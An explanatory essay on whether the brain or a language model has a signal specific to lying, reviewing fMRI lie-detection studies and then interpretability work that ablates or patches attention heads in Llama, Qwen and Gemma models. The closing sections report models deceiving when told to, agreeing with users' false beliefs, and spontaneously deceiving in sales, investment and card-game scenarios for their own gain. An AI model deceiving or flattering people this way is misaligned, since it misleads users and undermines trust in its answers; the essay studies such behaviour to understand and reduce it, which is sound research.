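When Parkinson's patients could cheat for a book coupon, they cheated less than healthy people rather than more, which does not fit the explanation well. The researchers suggested that the coupon may have tempted the patients less. That would agree with the evidence on the nucleus accumbens, but it adds an assumption to the explanation.

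A rival explanation is that people use the DLPFC to register how bad it would be to lie. Shuster and Levy read the damage and stimulation studies roughly this way. It would explain why damage made people less honest and why stimulation didn't affect people who were determined to cheat. It explains less about the Parkinson's patients, who were following instructions and had nothing to feel guilty about.

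### An honesty switch?

On either explanation, the DLPFC is not a lie center, because Zhu's patients could still lie and did so more readily. Their damage was mostly on one side, so the other side might have compensated. That would explain why they could still lie as well as before, but not why they became more willing to lie.

Some journalists drew the opposite conclusion. Big Think's *Scientists Identify The Brain's "Honesty Switch"*, an article about Zhu's study, described the DLPFC as the likely place where the brain turns honesty on. The phrase came partly from the researchers. One of them, Chiu, said they had asked whether the brain has a switch that controls the tradeoff between honesty and self-interest. Finding a part of the brain that affects how people make this tradeoff is much less surprising than finding one that makes them honest.

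Neither damage nor stimulation acted like a switch. Damage made honesty count for less in people's decisions. Stimulation reduced cheating but didn't end it, and the most determined cheats didn't respond at all. Cohn, one of the Zurich researchers, told PsyPost in *Non-invasive brain stimulation can increase honest behavior* that the right DLPFC is most likely not the only region responsible for honesty.

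*Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* reviews several studies in which the DLPFC was also active when people selfishly broke a moral norm. *Neuroanatomy and Neurophysiology of the Corrupt-Prone Brain*, a review of research on corruption, instead associates greater DLPFC activity with putting moral norms ahead of self-interest. Both could be right if people use the area to deal with the conflict between the two, whichever they choose.

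Maréchal and colleagues make a more careful case for specialization. They argue that their results fit theories in which the brain has evolved mechanisms dedicated to controlling complex social behavior. The stimulation did leave choices about risk and delay unchanged, but these choices don't set money against a principle. A better comparison is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted unfair offers more often after stimulation that dampened the right DLPFC. These people had to weigh money against fairness, but nobody in the game has to lie or resist lying.

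## Is any brain signal specific to lying?

People hold back answers, guess what others believe and weigh money against principles even when they aren't lying, so activity in a brain area that supports these processes does not by itself show that someone is lying. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for concluding from an active region that a particular mental process has occurred. Most experiments on lying reason in the other direction, since the researchers already know which answers are lies and look for the regions that respond.

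### From an active region to a lie

An invented example shows how badly reverse inference can go wrong when lies are rare. Suppose a region is active during 80 percent of lies and 40 percent of truthful answers, and one answer in ten is a lie. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are lies and 900 are true. The region is active during 80 of the lies and 360 of the true answers, so the probability that an answer is a lie when the region is active is

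80 / (80 + 360) ≈ 0.18

The activity is some evidence of lying, since it raises the probability of a lie from 10 percent to 18 percent. But anyone who treated it as proof would be wrong 82 percent of the time.

When lies are rare, a region's inactivity during true answers matters more than its activity during every lie. If the region were active during every lie but still active during 40 percent of true answers, the probability that its activity indicated a lie would rise only to 22 percent. If it were active during 80 percent of lies, as in the original example, it would have to be active during fewer than 9 percent of true answers for that probability to reach 50 percent.

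The regions that respond most consistently to lying seem much less selective. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* notes that researchers have linked the anterior cingulate to working memory, task switching, reward, and conflict between competing responses, among other things. They have linked the anterior insula to changes in blood pressure, heart rate, and body temperature. An honest suspect who is frightened and trying to remember the details of an alibi could use both areas.

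### Recognizing something without lying about it

In many experiments on lying, participants choose or handle an object before the scan and then deny having done so, so the object they lie about is also the one they remember best. To separate the effects of lying and memory on brain activity, researchers can show participants the object without asking them to lie.

Hakun, Seelig and colleagues (2008), in *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the Concealed Information Test*, tested three people. Each chose a number between three and eight, then saw a series of numbers in the scanner. When they denied having chosen their number, it produced more activity in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex than the other numbers did. This resembled the pattern in the team's earlier experiments, which had 40 participants in total. But the chosen number produced the same pattern in all three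 when they only looked at the numbers without answering.

Three people is a very small group, though strikingly, all of them showed the effect. They might also have felt they were still hiding their number while they looked at it. An experiment in which nobody had anything to hide would be more convincing.

In *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information rely on memory-related effects*, Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues (2009) had participants memorize pictures of banknotes and playing cards, then showed them these pictures again among unfamiliar ones. Participants pressed a button whenever a picture appeared and were not asked whether they recognized it. The memorized items produced larger responses in the inferior frontal cortex on both sides, the right supramarginal gyrus and the supplementary motor area. The size of the response seemed to depend on how deeply people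 had processed an item when they memorized it.

The inferior frontal cortex and supramarginal gyrus also appear on the pooled maps of lying. Meier and colleagues had singled out the supramarginal gyrus as important for the social side of deception, but it responded here even though participants had nobody to deceive. Some of its activity in studies of lying may therefore come from recognizing a familiar item.

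Recognition can't explain every result. In the coin-flip and die-rolling tasks, people don't lie about a memorized object, and in the Sheffield Lie Test they answer the same questions both truthfully and falsely. But recognition is a serious problem for the experiments with hidden cards, secret numbers and stolen rings, which include some of the best-known claims of successful lie detection.

Orlov and Kartashov (2025) recorded fMRI and polygraph data together while 23 male students concealed personal information. They report that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps people assess how significant something is to them. This could help detect concealed knowledge, because a guilty person may react to details that mean nothing to an innocent one. But people's own names and birthdays are significant to them whether or not they are hiding that information.

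### A disputed candidate

One possible exception is the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. In *Reply to Zhen and Yu*, Bellucci, Wang and colleagues (2022) defend their meta-analysis from the year before, which covered 58 imaging studies with 1,211 participants. They had concluded that many regions linked to dishonesty reflect more general processes, such as carrying out instructions. When people lied by choice, however, the studies consistently found activity in the perigenual cingulate, which the researchers connected with the motivation to lie.

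Zhen and Yu (2022), in *Spontaneous dishonesty does not specifically engage the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex*, pointed out mistakes in the meta-analysis's data. For some studies, the meta-analysis counted everyone recruited instead of only the people in the relevant comparison. For example, it listed 35 participants for Greene and Paxton's coin-flip experiment, although the comparison involved only the 14 people in the dishonest group. That comparison was also unsuitable because it measured activity while these people truthfully reported losses they could have lied about.

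Zhen and Yu corrected the sample sizes, changed the comparisons for four studies, removed three studies and added seven. This gave them 19 contrasts with 153 activation peaks and 354 participants. When they pooled the peaks using activation likelihood estimation (ALE), the peaks clustered consistently only in the right inferior parietal lobe. They questioned whether fMRI can reliably distinguish between lies and truths that people tell by choice.

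In their reply, Bellucci and colleagues acknowledged that some of their sample sizes were wrong, corrected them, and reran the analysis with 16 studies. The perigenual cingulate stood out again, and so did the right inferior frontal gyrus. They defended nearly all of their choices about which studies and comparisons to include, and said that the debatable ones made up less than 7 percent of the total.

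The two teams also disagreed about whether the inflated sample sizes mattered. In ALE, a larger study gives a taller, narrower blob around each peak. Zhen and Yu argued that this can produce false positives, while Bellucci and colleagues replied that narrower blobs are less likely to overlap. Either effect is possible, depending on how close the peaks are. But both teams have now used corrected sample sizes and still get different maps, so most of the difference probably comes from which studies and comparisons they included.

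Neither selection is clearly better. Greene and Paxton's admitted losses don't belong in a map of dishonesty, so Zhen and Yu were right to replace them. But in four of the seven studies they added, participants could choose which answers to get wrong, but researchers had told them to fake poor memory or hearing. Zhen and Yu themselves say that such instructions remove the emotional burden and moral significance of lying.

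The perigenual cingulate also didn't disappear altogether from Zhen and Yu's analysis. Its highest ALE score fell from 0.018 to 0.014, while the inferior parietal lobe stood out with a score of 0.016, so a small change in the selection of studies might bring the cingulate back. Bellucci and colleagues argue that people who lie by choice do not recruit the regions classically associated with cognitive control, but their new map includes the right inferior frontal gyrus, one of the areas most often linked to response inhibition.

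Even if the perigenual cingulate responds consistently when people choose to lie, that response may not be specific to lying. Bellucci and colleagues agree that people can be as motivated to be honest as to be dishonest. If the region reflects motivation, it might be just as active when someone tells a truth that matters to them, such as a confession that will cost them money.

### Accuracy in individual people

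A brain signal can be useful for lie detection even if it isn't specific to lying, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though burnt toast can set it off. The practical value of a lie detection method depends on how often it is right about a particular person.

Langleben, Hakun and Seelig (2016), in *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection*, cite laboratory studies in which computer programs identified deception in individual people with more than 90 percent accuracy. These programs, called classifiers, learn from labelled scans how to combine activity across the brain into a single score. Accuracy with other methods has been as low as 69 percent.

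Most of these studies combined many answers from the same person and compared that person's lies with their truths. Judging a single statement is much harder. By 2014, only two studies had reported accuracies for single statements, of 78 and 88 percent. Both used data from Langleben's 2005 card experiment, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting the rare "yes" answers.

Kozel and colleagues tested a situation closer to a real investigation, where the question is whether a person is lying at all. They started with 36 people who had taken part in a mock crime and kept the 25 whose lies their method had correctly identified. Some of these people then took part in a second mock crime and others did not, but all of them denied it. The method classified everyone who had committed the second crime as lying, but it also classified 67 percent of the innocent people as lying, even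 though the researchers had selected people on whom the method had already worked.

If the test were given to 100 innocent people and one guilty person, it would flag the guilty person and 67 of the innocent ones, so fewer than 1.5 percent of the people flagged would be guilty.

People can also try to beat the test. In one laboratory experiment, accuracy fell from 100 to 33 percent when participants made finger and toe movements too small to see. The people most likely to face a lie detector may also differ from the students who usually take part in research. For instance, many offenders with antisocial personality disorder did not show the usual prefrontal activity when researchers told them to lie.

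United States courts have been unconvinced. In 2010, a defendant named Semrau, on trial for Medicare fraud, offered brain scans by Cephos as evidence that he was telling the truth. One of his three scanning sessions had indicated deception, but the company discounted it because he was tired. The magistrate judge recommended excluding the scans, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and the district judge agreed.

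### Connections between regions

Brain areas that are not specific to lying might still work together in a way that is. To look for this, researchers measure functional connectivity, or how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together.

In *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* (2015), Jiang, Liu and colleagues analyzed scans of 32 people who had each picked three of ten pictures. In the truth condition, participants said honestly whether each picture was one of their three. In another condition, they reversed every answer. In the lie condition, they followed their own plan to deceive others without getting caught, answering some questions truthfully and others falsely.

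The researchers divided the brain into 160 regions and measured the connectivity of all 12,720 possible pairs. A classifier that used the 17 most informative pairs distinguished the lie condition from the truth condition with 82.8 percent accuracy. Many of the most informative connections involved the cerebellum or two networks that support general control over behavior.

About 44 percent of the answers in the lie condition were true, so the classifier's accuracy came largely from distinguishing people following a secret plan from people answering simple questions. The classifier compared the lie condition only with plain truths, although the reversed answers would have been a closer comparison for the false statements.

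The figure also depended on how the data were analyzed. Jiang and colleagues summarized each region's activity with two signals and gave these to the classifier as separate examples. When they used only one signal per region, or put both into the same example, accuracy never rose above 62.5 percent. They also tried different numbers of connections and reported the number that worked best, so accuracy would probably be lower with new participants.

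Kireev, Korotkov and colleagues (2017), in *Deceptive but Not Honest Manipulative Actions Are Associated with Increased Interaction*, compared lies with true statements that were also meant to mislead. Their 24 participants played an arrow game, similar to the one Zheltyakova and colleagues later analyzed, in which they could mislead a computer opponent by lying or by telling the truth. In control trials, they simply reported the arrow's direction correctly.

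The researchers chose a spot at the front of the left middle frontal gyrus that was active during both lies and misleading truths, and looked for regions whose activity became more closely coupled with it. Its coupling with the right temporoparietal junction was stronger during both kinds of statement than during the control trials. Its coupling with the left inferior frontal gyrus was stronger during lies than during misleading truths. No region was more strongly coupled with it during misleading truths than during lies.

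This comparison is better matched than most because participants were trying to mislead the same opponent in both cases. The coupling with the temporoparietal junction seems to be associated with the attempt to mislead, and the coupling with the inferior frontal gyrus with the false statement. This is some evidence that lying uses a pattern of communication between brain regions more than other forms of deception do.

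However, Kireev and colleagues discuss a simpler explanation, which is that the coupling may reflect the effort of pressing a button that didn't match the arrow on the screen, as participants had to do when they lied. Lies took slightly longer than misleading truths, averaging 1,067 milliseconds compared with 1,037, and participants with stronger coupling during lies tended to be slower. People would face the same mismatch if the experimenter openly asked them to press "down" for every upward arrow. The control trials did not test this because the correct button always matched the arrow.

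### Lies that are no harder than truths

If a classifier mostly detects effort, it should fail when lies and truths are equally difficult. Feng, Hung and Hsieh (2022), in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*, balanced the difficulty of lying and telling the truth, and collected instructed and spontaneous answers separately. They could still distinguish lies from truths in some brain regions. Effort therefore probably does not fully explain earlier results, although equally difficult lies and truths may still differ in other ways, such as what people have to remember.

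*The path of dishonesty* (2023) makes a stronger claim, based on EEG recordings of 150 people. It divides the brain's electrical activity into a series of brief states, each with its own pattern across the scalp. According to the study, lying takes longer because it involves an additional mental process, late in the sequence, that is "unique" to dishonesty.

An extra step near the end suggests that lying doesn't just slow down every stage of an answer. But "unique" here can only mean that the step occurred when people were dishonest and not when they were honest in the same experiment. People might need a similar step before other difficult answers, such as when they correct a first impression or decide to break a promise openly.

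### The same game without a lie

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the most direct tests of specificity so far. They designed two games with the same players, choices and payments. Participants could gain by lying in one game and by being selfish without saying anything false in the other.

In both games, the participant in the scanner saw two options, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for another player, or the reverse. The other player chose between the options without seeing the amounts, so they had to rely on a message from the participant. In the deception game, the message was a claim of fact, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B." In the control game, it was only a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A." Participants could recommend the same selfish option in both games, but they would have to lie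 only in the deception game.

Participants learned that receivers in earlier studies had followed the message 78 percent of the time, so they had reason to expect a lie to work and little reason to mislead the receiver by telling the truth. They recommended the selfish option in 54.6 percent of the rounds where this required a lie, compared with 61.9 percent of the rounds where it didn't. The difference suggests that some people who were willing to be selfish were reluctant to lie.

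Lee and colleagues scanned 40 people and analyzed the 33 who had varied their choices enough in both games. They trained a classifier on 32 people's scans from the deception game, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. When they gave the classifier one average image of a person's lies and one of their truths, it told them apart for 78.8 percent of people.

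The classifier did much worse with individual answers. It rated a randomly chosen lie as more lie-like than a randomly chosen truth 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The result was statistically reliable, but the classifier would be a very poor lie detector.

The researchers then used the same classifier on the control game, where nobody was lying. It tended to rate selfish recommendations as more like lies than generous ones. When the researchers counted selfish choices as "lies", the classifier was right for 69.7 percent of people and 55.4 percent of individual choices. Neither result was reliably different from its performance on actual lies. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from merely selfish recommendations.

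Much of the brain activity that looked specific to lying therefore reflected something that selfish people do in both games, perhaps thinking about the money, predicting what the other player would do, or feeling uncomfortable about treating that person unfairly. Without the control game, the researchers could easily have mistaken this activity for a sign of deception.

### Removing the shared signal

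Lee and colleagues next tested whether any signal specific to the deception game remained. They first excluded from the analysis the parts of the brain that predicted selfish choices in the control game. Excluding only the most predictive parts made little difference, and excluding more also made the classifier worse at detecting lies. They had similar problems when they labelled all the control choices as "truth" during training, and when they tried to subtract the variation in control choices from the choices in the deception game.

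The researchers' own method, dual-goal tuning, keeps all the brain regions but changes how the classifier combines them. The original classifier gives every voxel (a small block of brain tissue) a weight, multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight, and adds up the results to get a score. Dual-goal tuning adjusts the weights so that the score still separates lies from truths in the deception game but performs at chance in the control game.

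Let b be the list of original weights, and let C be a list showing how strongly activity in each voxel varies with selfish choices in the control game. The new weights are

b′ = b − λ [(b · C) / (C · C)] C

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The term after the minus sign is the part of the original weights that points in the same direction as C, and λ sets how much of it to remove. If λ is 1, b′ · C is zero, so the score no longer varies with selfishness in the data used to calculate C. Other people's brains will differ somewhat, so the researchers tuned λ to bring performance in the control game to chance for people outside the training data.

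Suppose there are only two voxels, with original weights of 3 and 1, and a selfish choice raises activity by one unit in both. Selfishness then adds 3 + 1 = 4 to the score. With λ set to 1, the formula subtracts 2 from each weight, leaving 1 and −1, so a selfish choice now adds 1 − 1 = 0. If lying also raises activity in the first voxel by an extra unit, that unit adds 1 to the score instead of the 3 it would have added before the adjustment, so the signal is weaker but still present.

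After dual-goal tuning, the classifier scored 56.0 percent on individual lies and truths, almost as high as before. Its scores in the control game were no longer detectably related to selfish choices. It could also distinguish lies from selfish recommendations slightly better than chance (53.3 percent), which none of the other methods could do.

The researchers also trained classifiers on small spheres of 33 voxels throughout the brain to see where this information came from. The left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the brain, predicted lies well before the correction but not after it. The superior frontal gyrus and the upper part of the anterior cingulate continued to predict lies, and both also appear on the pooled maps of lying.

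The failure of the first method suggests that signals related to lying and to selfishness are mixed together in the same voxels. If a separate region had carried most of the information about lying, removing the areas that responded to selfishness should not have reduced accuracy much. A pattern spread across the brain may therefore carry some information about deception even if no region is dedicated to it.

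Given one lie and one selfish recommendation, the corrected classifier would pick out the lie only about 53 times in 100. The two kinds of message also came from different games and were worded differently, which might explain some of the signal. The signal is too weak to show whether a particular person was lying, and it would need to be replicated in other people before anyone could be confident that it exists.

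Lee and colleagues also avoid calling the remaining processes "unique" to deception. Only the deception game involved messages that could be true or false, so participants may have had to work out whether a statement was true before they sent it. They may also have used more working memory, held back an honest answer, or worried more about how they would look to the other player. Any of these could produce a signal in the deception game that was absent from the control game.

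The same method could help separate these possibilities. Lee and colleagues suggest adding control tasks that place different demands on executive control and social reasoning. For example, participants could send true messages that required overriding a well-practiced response, or true messages to a listener who was likely to doubt them. If the classifier could still identify lies after researchers removed the signals that lying shares with all of these tasks, the case for a pattern specific to lying would be much stronger.

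## Switching off parts of a language model that lies

Researchers can switch off a component of a language model, a method called ablation, and see whether the model still lies. This tests whether the model needs the component to lie much more cleanly than studies of brain damage or brain stimulation can in people. To find out whether the model also uses the component when it isn't lying, researchers still have to choose suitable honest tasks.

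### How an ablation experiment works

The researchers first choose questions that the model answers correctly without being told to lie, because otherwise a false answer might only mean that it doesn't know the right one. They then add an instruction to lie and keep the questions that the model reliably answers falsely. Although it is hard to say what a model believes, a model that answers truthfully when asked plainly and falsely when told to lie comes reasonably close to the definition of a liar.

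Next, researchers pick one component, such as an attention head, and replace its output with zero while the model processes the prompt. If the true answer becomes more likely, the component was helping to produce the lie. They restore it, try the next one, and rank the components by how much zeroing each one raises the probability of the true answer.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, use a selection rule that amounts to

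û = arg maxᵤ E [ p(true answer | do(aᵤ = 0), x) ]

Here x is a prompt that normally produces a lie, aᵤ is the output of component u, and do(aᵤ = 0) means the researchers force this output to zero. E is the average over all the prompts, and "arg max" picks the component with the highest average. Suppose the true answer has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on three prompts when one head is switched off, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 when another is switched off. The averages are 0.2 and 0.6, so the rule picks the second head.

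Switching off one head is rarely enough, and there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 heads from a model that has 1,024. Huan and colleagues therefore chose the heads one at a time. They found the most effective head to switch off, left it off, looked for the next head that helped most, and so on. Choosing 12 heads this way takes about 12,000 comparisons. This method can miss two heads that do the same job, because switching off either one alone changes little.

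The rule doesn't account for a component's other functions. A head used for both lying and arithmetic could score as high as one used only for lying, so the last step is to test the model's other abilities with the chosen components switched off.

Setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to lying, because zero is an unusual output for many heads. Some researchers instead use the head's average output, or use activation patching, which copies in the head's output from another run of the model.

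### Twelve heads out of 1,024

Huan and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. They asked it simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, with or without an instruction to lie.

The researchers first looked for where the lie formed, using a method called the logit lens, which converts the activations in a middle layer into a prediction of the next word, as if the model had stopped there. Chat models process text in small pieces called tokens, and a few standard tokens between the question and the answer mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. These template tokens contain no information about Australia, but possible answers appeared in their activations.

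When the model had to lie about the capital of Australia, its late layers favored the true answer, "Canberra", at the question mark. At one of the template tokens, the prediction was spread over false answers such as Sydney, Perth and New York. By the last token, the prediction had narrowed to Melbourne. Huan and colleagues call this "rehearsal". They also saw it during truthful answers, so an answer that appears early is not in itself a sign of lying.

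To test whether the model needed the template tokens, they switched off components at those tokens, usually across five neighboring layers at a time, and averaged the results over 200 prompts. Another language model rated how convincing each lie was. When they switched off the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, in roughly the first 15 layers, the model lied much less convincingly and often told the truth instead.

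They then blocked the flow of information between tokens. The results suggest that the template tokens take in the subject of the question, "Australia", around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The last token, which produces the first word of the answer, then reads the result around layer 13. Huan and colleagues call layers 10 to 15 critical for lying.

Within these layers, most heads made little difference. The researchers searched the whole model for the most important ones, using questions it got wrong less than 10 percent of the time normally and more than 90 percent of the time when told to lie. When they switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads, its rate of false answers fell to about its ordinary error rate, even though it was still being told to lie. The test counted anything other than the correct word as a lie, including nonsense, so the lower rate means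 the model was giving correct answers again.

Huan and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the important layers came somewhat later. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model.

They have much less evidence about longer answers. When told to make up an answer to the question of who Jeff Bezos is, the Llama model described a line cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya. With 20 attention heads switched off, it correctly described the founder of Amazon. This single example doesn't show how often the method works on longer answers, and the model had still been told to lie.

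### Testing the same parts on honest answers

Huan and colleagues conclude that the model has components dedicated to lying, based mainly on a control experiment. They switched off the same kinds of component at the template tokens while the model answered truthfully, and this made little difference to its answers. The score dipped around layer 2, but they attribute this to the model phrasing the truth in a way that their automatic scoring failed to recognize.

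The control shows that the model doesn't need these components for every answer, but it compares lies with very easy truths. The model only has to retrieve a fact to say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, whereas to lie it also has to follow an instruction about how to answer, avoid the most likely word, and find a plausible alternative. Asking it to name an Australian city that isn't the capital would make similar demands but call for an honest answer. If the model used the template tokens in the same way for that request, that use would not be specific to lying.

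The control also tested whole groups of components at the template tokens, while the 12-head result came from a separate search across all layers. So the control doesn't show whether the model could answer truthfully as well as before with just those 12 heads off.

Huan and colleagues measured how a different intervention, steering, affected a model's other abilities. They steered the model by adding a pattern associated with honesty to its activations. When the model had been told to lie, steering raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was 61.3 percent without steering, 59.4 percent at half strength and 59.7 percent at full strength.

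A loss of about two points on MMLU is small, but other tasks would probably suffer more. The researchers suggest that lying may overlap with creative and hypothetical thinking, so a better test would be to have the model write a story with a dishonest character or argue for a view it doesn't hold. The MMLU scores also don't measure how switching off the 12 heads would affect the model's other abilities, because steering changes the model in a different way.

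### Copying honesty into a lying model

Two years earlier, in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) had traced instructed lying to a small part of Llama-2-70b-chat, a larger and older model. They told it to lie about whether simple statements were true or false, using only statements that a smaller Llama model had judged correctly with high confidence. A model that guesses is right about half the time, so one that is right less than 5 percent of the time must be using the correct answer to choose the wrong one.

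Researchers copied activations from an honest run into a lying run on the same statement, instead of switching attention heads off. Copying them in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2 to 63 percent. They then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 heads in these layers made any difference on 50 test statements. Copying just those heads, 0.9 percent of the model's total, raised accuracy on a larger set of science statements to 83 percent. Copying from the lying run into the honest run made the model lie, reducing its accuracy from 96 to 20 percent.

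Patching the same 46 heads also worked with other instructions and topics, but not equally well. With a reworded instruction to lie, the patched model was correct about 98 percent of the time on science facts. With the original instruction, it was correct only 46 percent of the time on chemical elements, compared with 65 percent for the honest model.

Campbell and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether a statement was true. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs. In later layers, many were wrong most of the time, and some were only 10 percent accurate. The model may therefore first compute whether the statement is true and then reverse the result.

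Copying activations from an honest run into 46 heads was often enough to make the lying model answer truthfully, but these experiments do not show that the model would be unable to lie with those heads switched off. The honest run used the same statement, so the copied activations may have contained the correct answer as well as, or instead of, an intention to be honest. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal might concern truth, intent, or something more general, such as the choice of answer word.

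One of their prompts could have helped separate these possibilities. It was an instruction to answer "True" to false statements and "False" to true ones, without any mention of lies or deception. If the model had followed it, the researchers could have checked whether an openly requested reversal uses the same heads. But the model mostly didn't follow the instruction and still labeled between 81 and 91 percent of the science statements correctly.

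### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Language models also give false answers when nobody tells them to. One common case is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. This might be an honest mistake if the model has no information that the user is wrong, but it is closer to a lie if the model detects the error and agrees anyway.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Pandey (2026) investigated this in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. In the sycophancy task, a user stated a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. In a second task, the model judged whether a statement was true or false. The paper calls this task "factual lying", but the model was not asked to say anything false.

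For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong claims. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 highest-ranked heads were the same in both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 percent. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a "this statement is wrong" signal, both when a model evaluates a claim on its own and when a user presses it to agree.

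With the 13 shared heads switched off, Gemma-2-2B agreed with false beliefs 81 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. Its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed, from 69 to 70 percent. So the heads seem to help this model contradict the user, and it is less truthful without them. Switching off the heads that Huan and colleagues found had the opposite effect and restored truthful answers.

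The heads are therefore poor candidates for a lie center. The "this statement is wrong" signal would be as useful for correcting an error as for avoiding the truth. Since accuracy survived, honest evaluation seems to share these heads without depending on them, and the model may have other ways to reach the same judgment. However, 69 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the test might miss a modest loss of ability. Qwen3-8B scored 50 percent both before and after, so its scores can't show whether its ability survived.

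Results from other models make the role of these heads less clear. Qwen3-8B at first agreed with every false belief in the test, and switching off its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of 57 shared heads with their averages had no clear effect. Pandey suggests that larger models have backup routes that compensate. Removing a pattern associated with sycophancy from that model's activations did change its behavior. The signal therefore still seems to matter, but the model doesn't need those heads to carry it.

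Pandey also compared sycophancy with instructed lying in seven models. The overlap was usually smaller, and in five models the two tasks shared fewer than half of their top heads. In Gemma-2-2B, they shared 6 of 15, which is 5.5 times as many as expected by chance. But unrelated tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, produced overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance, so this overlap is weak evidence of a special link between sycophancy and instructed lying. The connections between heads are stronger evidence, because in Gemma-2-2B and Microsoft's Phi-4, the connections that mattered most in one task also tended to matter most in the others.

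Training can change how often a model agrees with false beliefs without removing the heads that sycophancy shares with honest evaluation. Meta produced Llama-3.3-70B by giving Llama-3.1-70B new training after the initial stage. Sycophancy fell from 39 to 3.5 percent, but sycophancy and honest evaluation still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, down from 57. One might have expected a bigger drop if those heads served only to produce sycophantic answers.

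### When a model commits to deceiving

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for the moment when deception becomes likely. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) did this in four such models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They put the models in five situations where deception would benefit them, but never told them to deceive. The situations were bluffing in a card game, guiding someone through a maze for a fee per instruction, recommending investments on commission, selling a car with hidden defects, and negotiating a job offer.

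The researchers knew the full facts of each situation, so they could label most outcomes by rule. In the card game, a player deceived whenever the cards didn't match the announced rank. The labels are less convincing in the maze, where any recommendation off the shortest route counted as deceptive. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that some of these recommendations may have been poor advice with no intent to mislead.

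To find out how each sentence of reasoning affected the outcome, they kept the text up to the end of that sentence and had the model finish it 50 times. The estimated probability of deception after sentence k is

p̂(k) = (1/M) Σ dⱼ

where M is the number of continuations, here 50, and dⱼ is 1 if continuation j ends in deception and 0 if it doesn't. If 15 of the 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 are deceptive after it, that sentence raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.7. The researchers counted any rise of more than 0.3 as a commitment to deceive. With 50 continuations, a change that large is about three times the standard error, so it would rarely happen by chance at any one sentence.

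Commitments of this kind appeared in 58 percent of deceptive reasoning traces from one model but only 16 percent from another. On average, the first came between 57 and 67 percent of the way through. In three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no such jump, and deception may have become likely gradually or been likely from the beginning. The rate also varied by situation, with one model making a sudden commitment in 78 percent of its deceptive traces when selling cars but only 4 percent when negotiating an offer.

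Merrill and Srivastava then looked for heads that supported these commitments. At a point just before the model committed to deceiving, they compared the deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model could have written instead. Copying activations from the honest sentence into a selected set of heads made the deceptive sentence less likely. They chose the heads using only the card game, and the sets contained 0.8 to 8.3 percent of each model's heads.

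In the other four situations, patching these heads reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31 to 77 percent, depending on the model. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads usually reduced it by less than 15 percent. The results suggest that bluffing at cards and hiding a car's defects depend on some of the same heads, although the two involve different words and kinds of deception.

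Making one sentence less probable doesn't necessarily reduce deception, because the model could make the same decision in other words. The effect was much smaller when the researchers tested behavior directly in one model. Adding a pattern associated with honesty to the selected heads while the model wrote its next 50 tokens reduced deception from 63 to 52 percent on average. They point out that the model could still commit to deceiving after the intervention stopped, so a longer intervention might reduce deception further.

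The models also committed suddenly to honesty in 21 to 71 percent of honest traces, so committing to an answer partway through is not unique to deception. The selected heads might help a model settle on any course of action, in which case copying in activations from any alternative sentence would weaken the original choice. Merrill and Srivastava partly addressed this by copying in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences, which had less effect than activations from honest sentences. A closer comparison would have a model choose between two honest options, such as recommending one of two equally good investments, and check whether the same heads affected that choice.

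### Necessary without being dedicated

The large effects of such small sets of heads don't show that these models have a lie center, because other behaviors may depend on the same heads. Suppose one of the 12 heads in the Llama model carries the instruction from the user's prompt to the template tokens. Switching it off would stop the model from lying on request, but it might also stop the model from answering in French or in rhyme on request. A comparison with plain true answers would not reveal this, because the model can give those without any special instruction.

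Most experiments use instructed lies, so they face Kanwisher's objection that someone who gives a false answer on request is only doing as told. This objection applies to models too. A more recent study, *Representations in Motion* (2026), again identifies the attention heads that drive lying by comparing honest prompts with 20 prompts that tell the model to lie.

This matters to developers, who mostly want to prevent lies that nobody asked for. If the 12 heads mainly carry instructions, a model could lose them and still mislead a customer to make a sale. Researchers could test this by using instructed lies to find the heads, then switching them off in situations like those Merrill and Srivastava designed. If deception continued as before, the heads would be helping the model follow instructions to lie rather than deceive in general.

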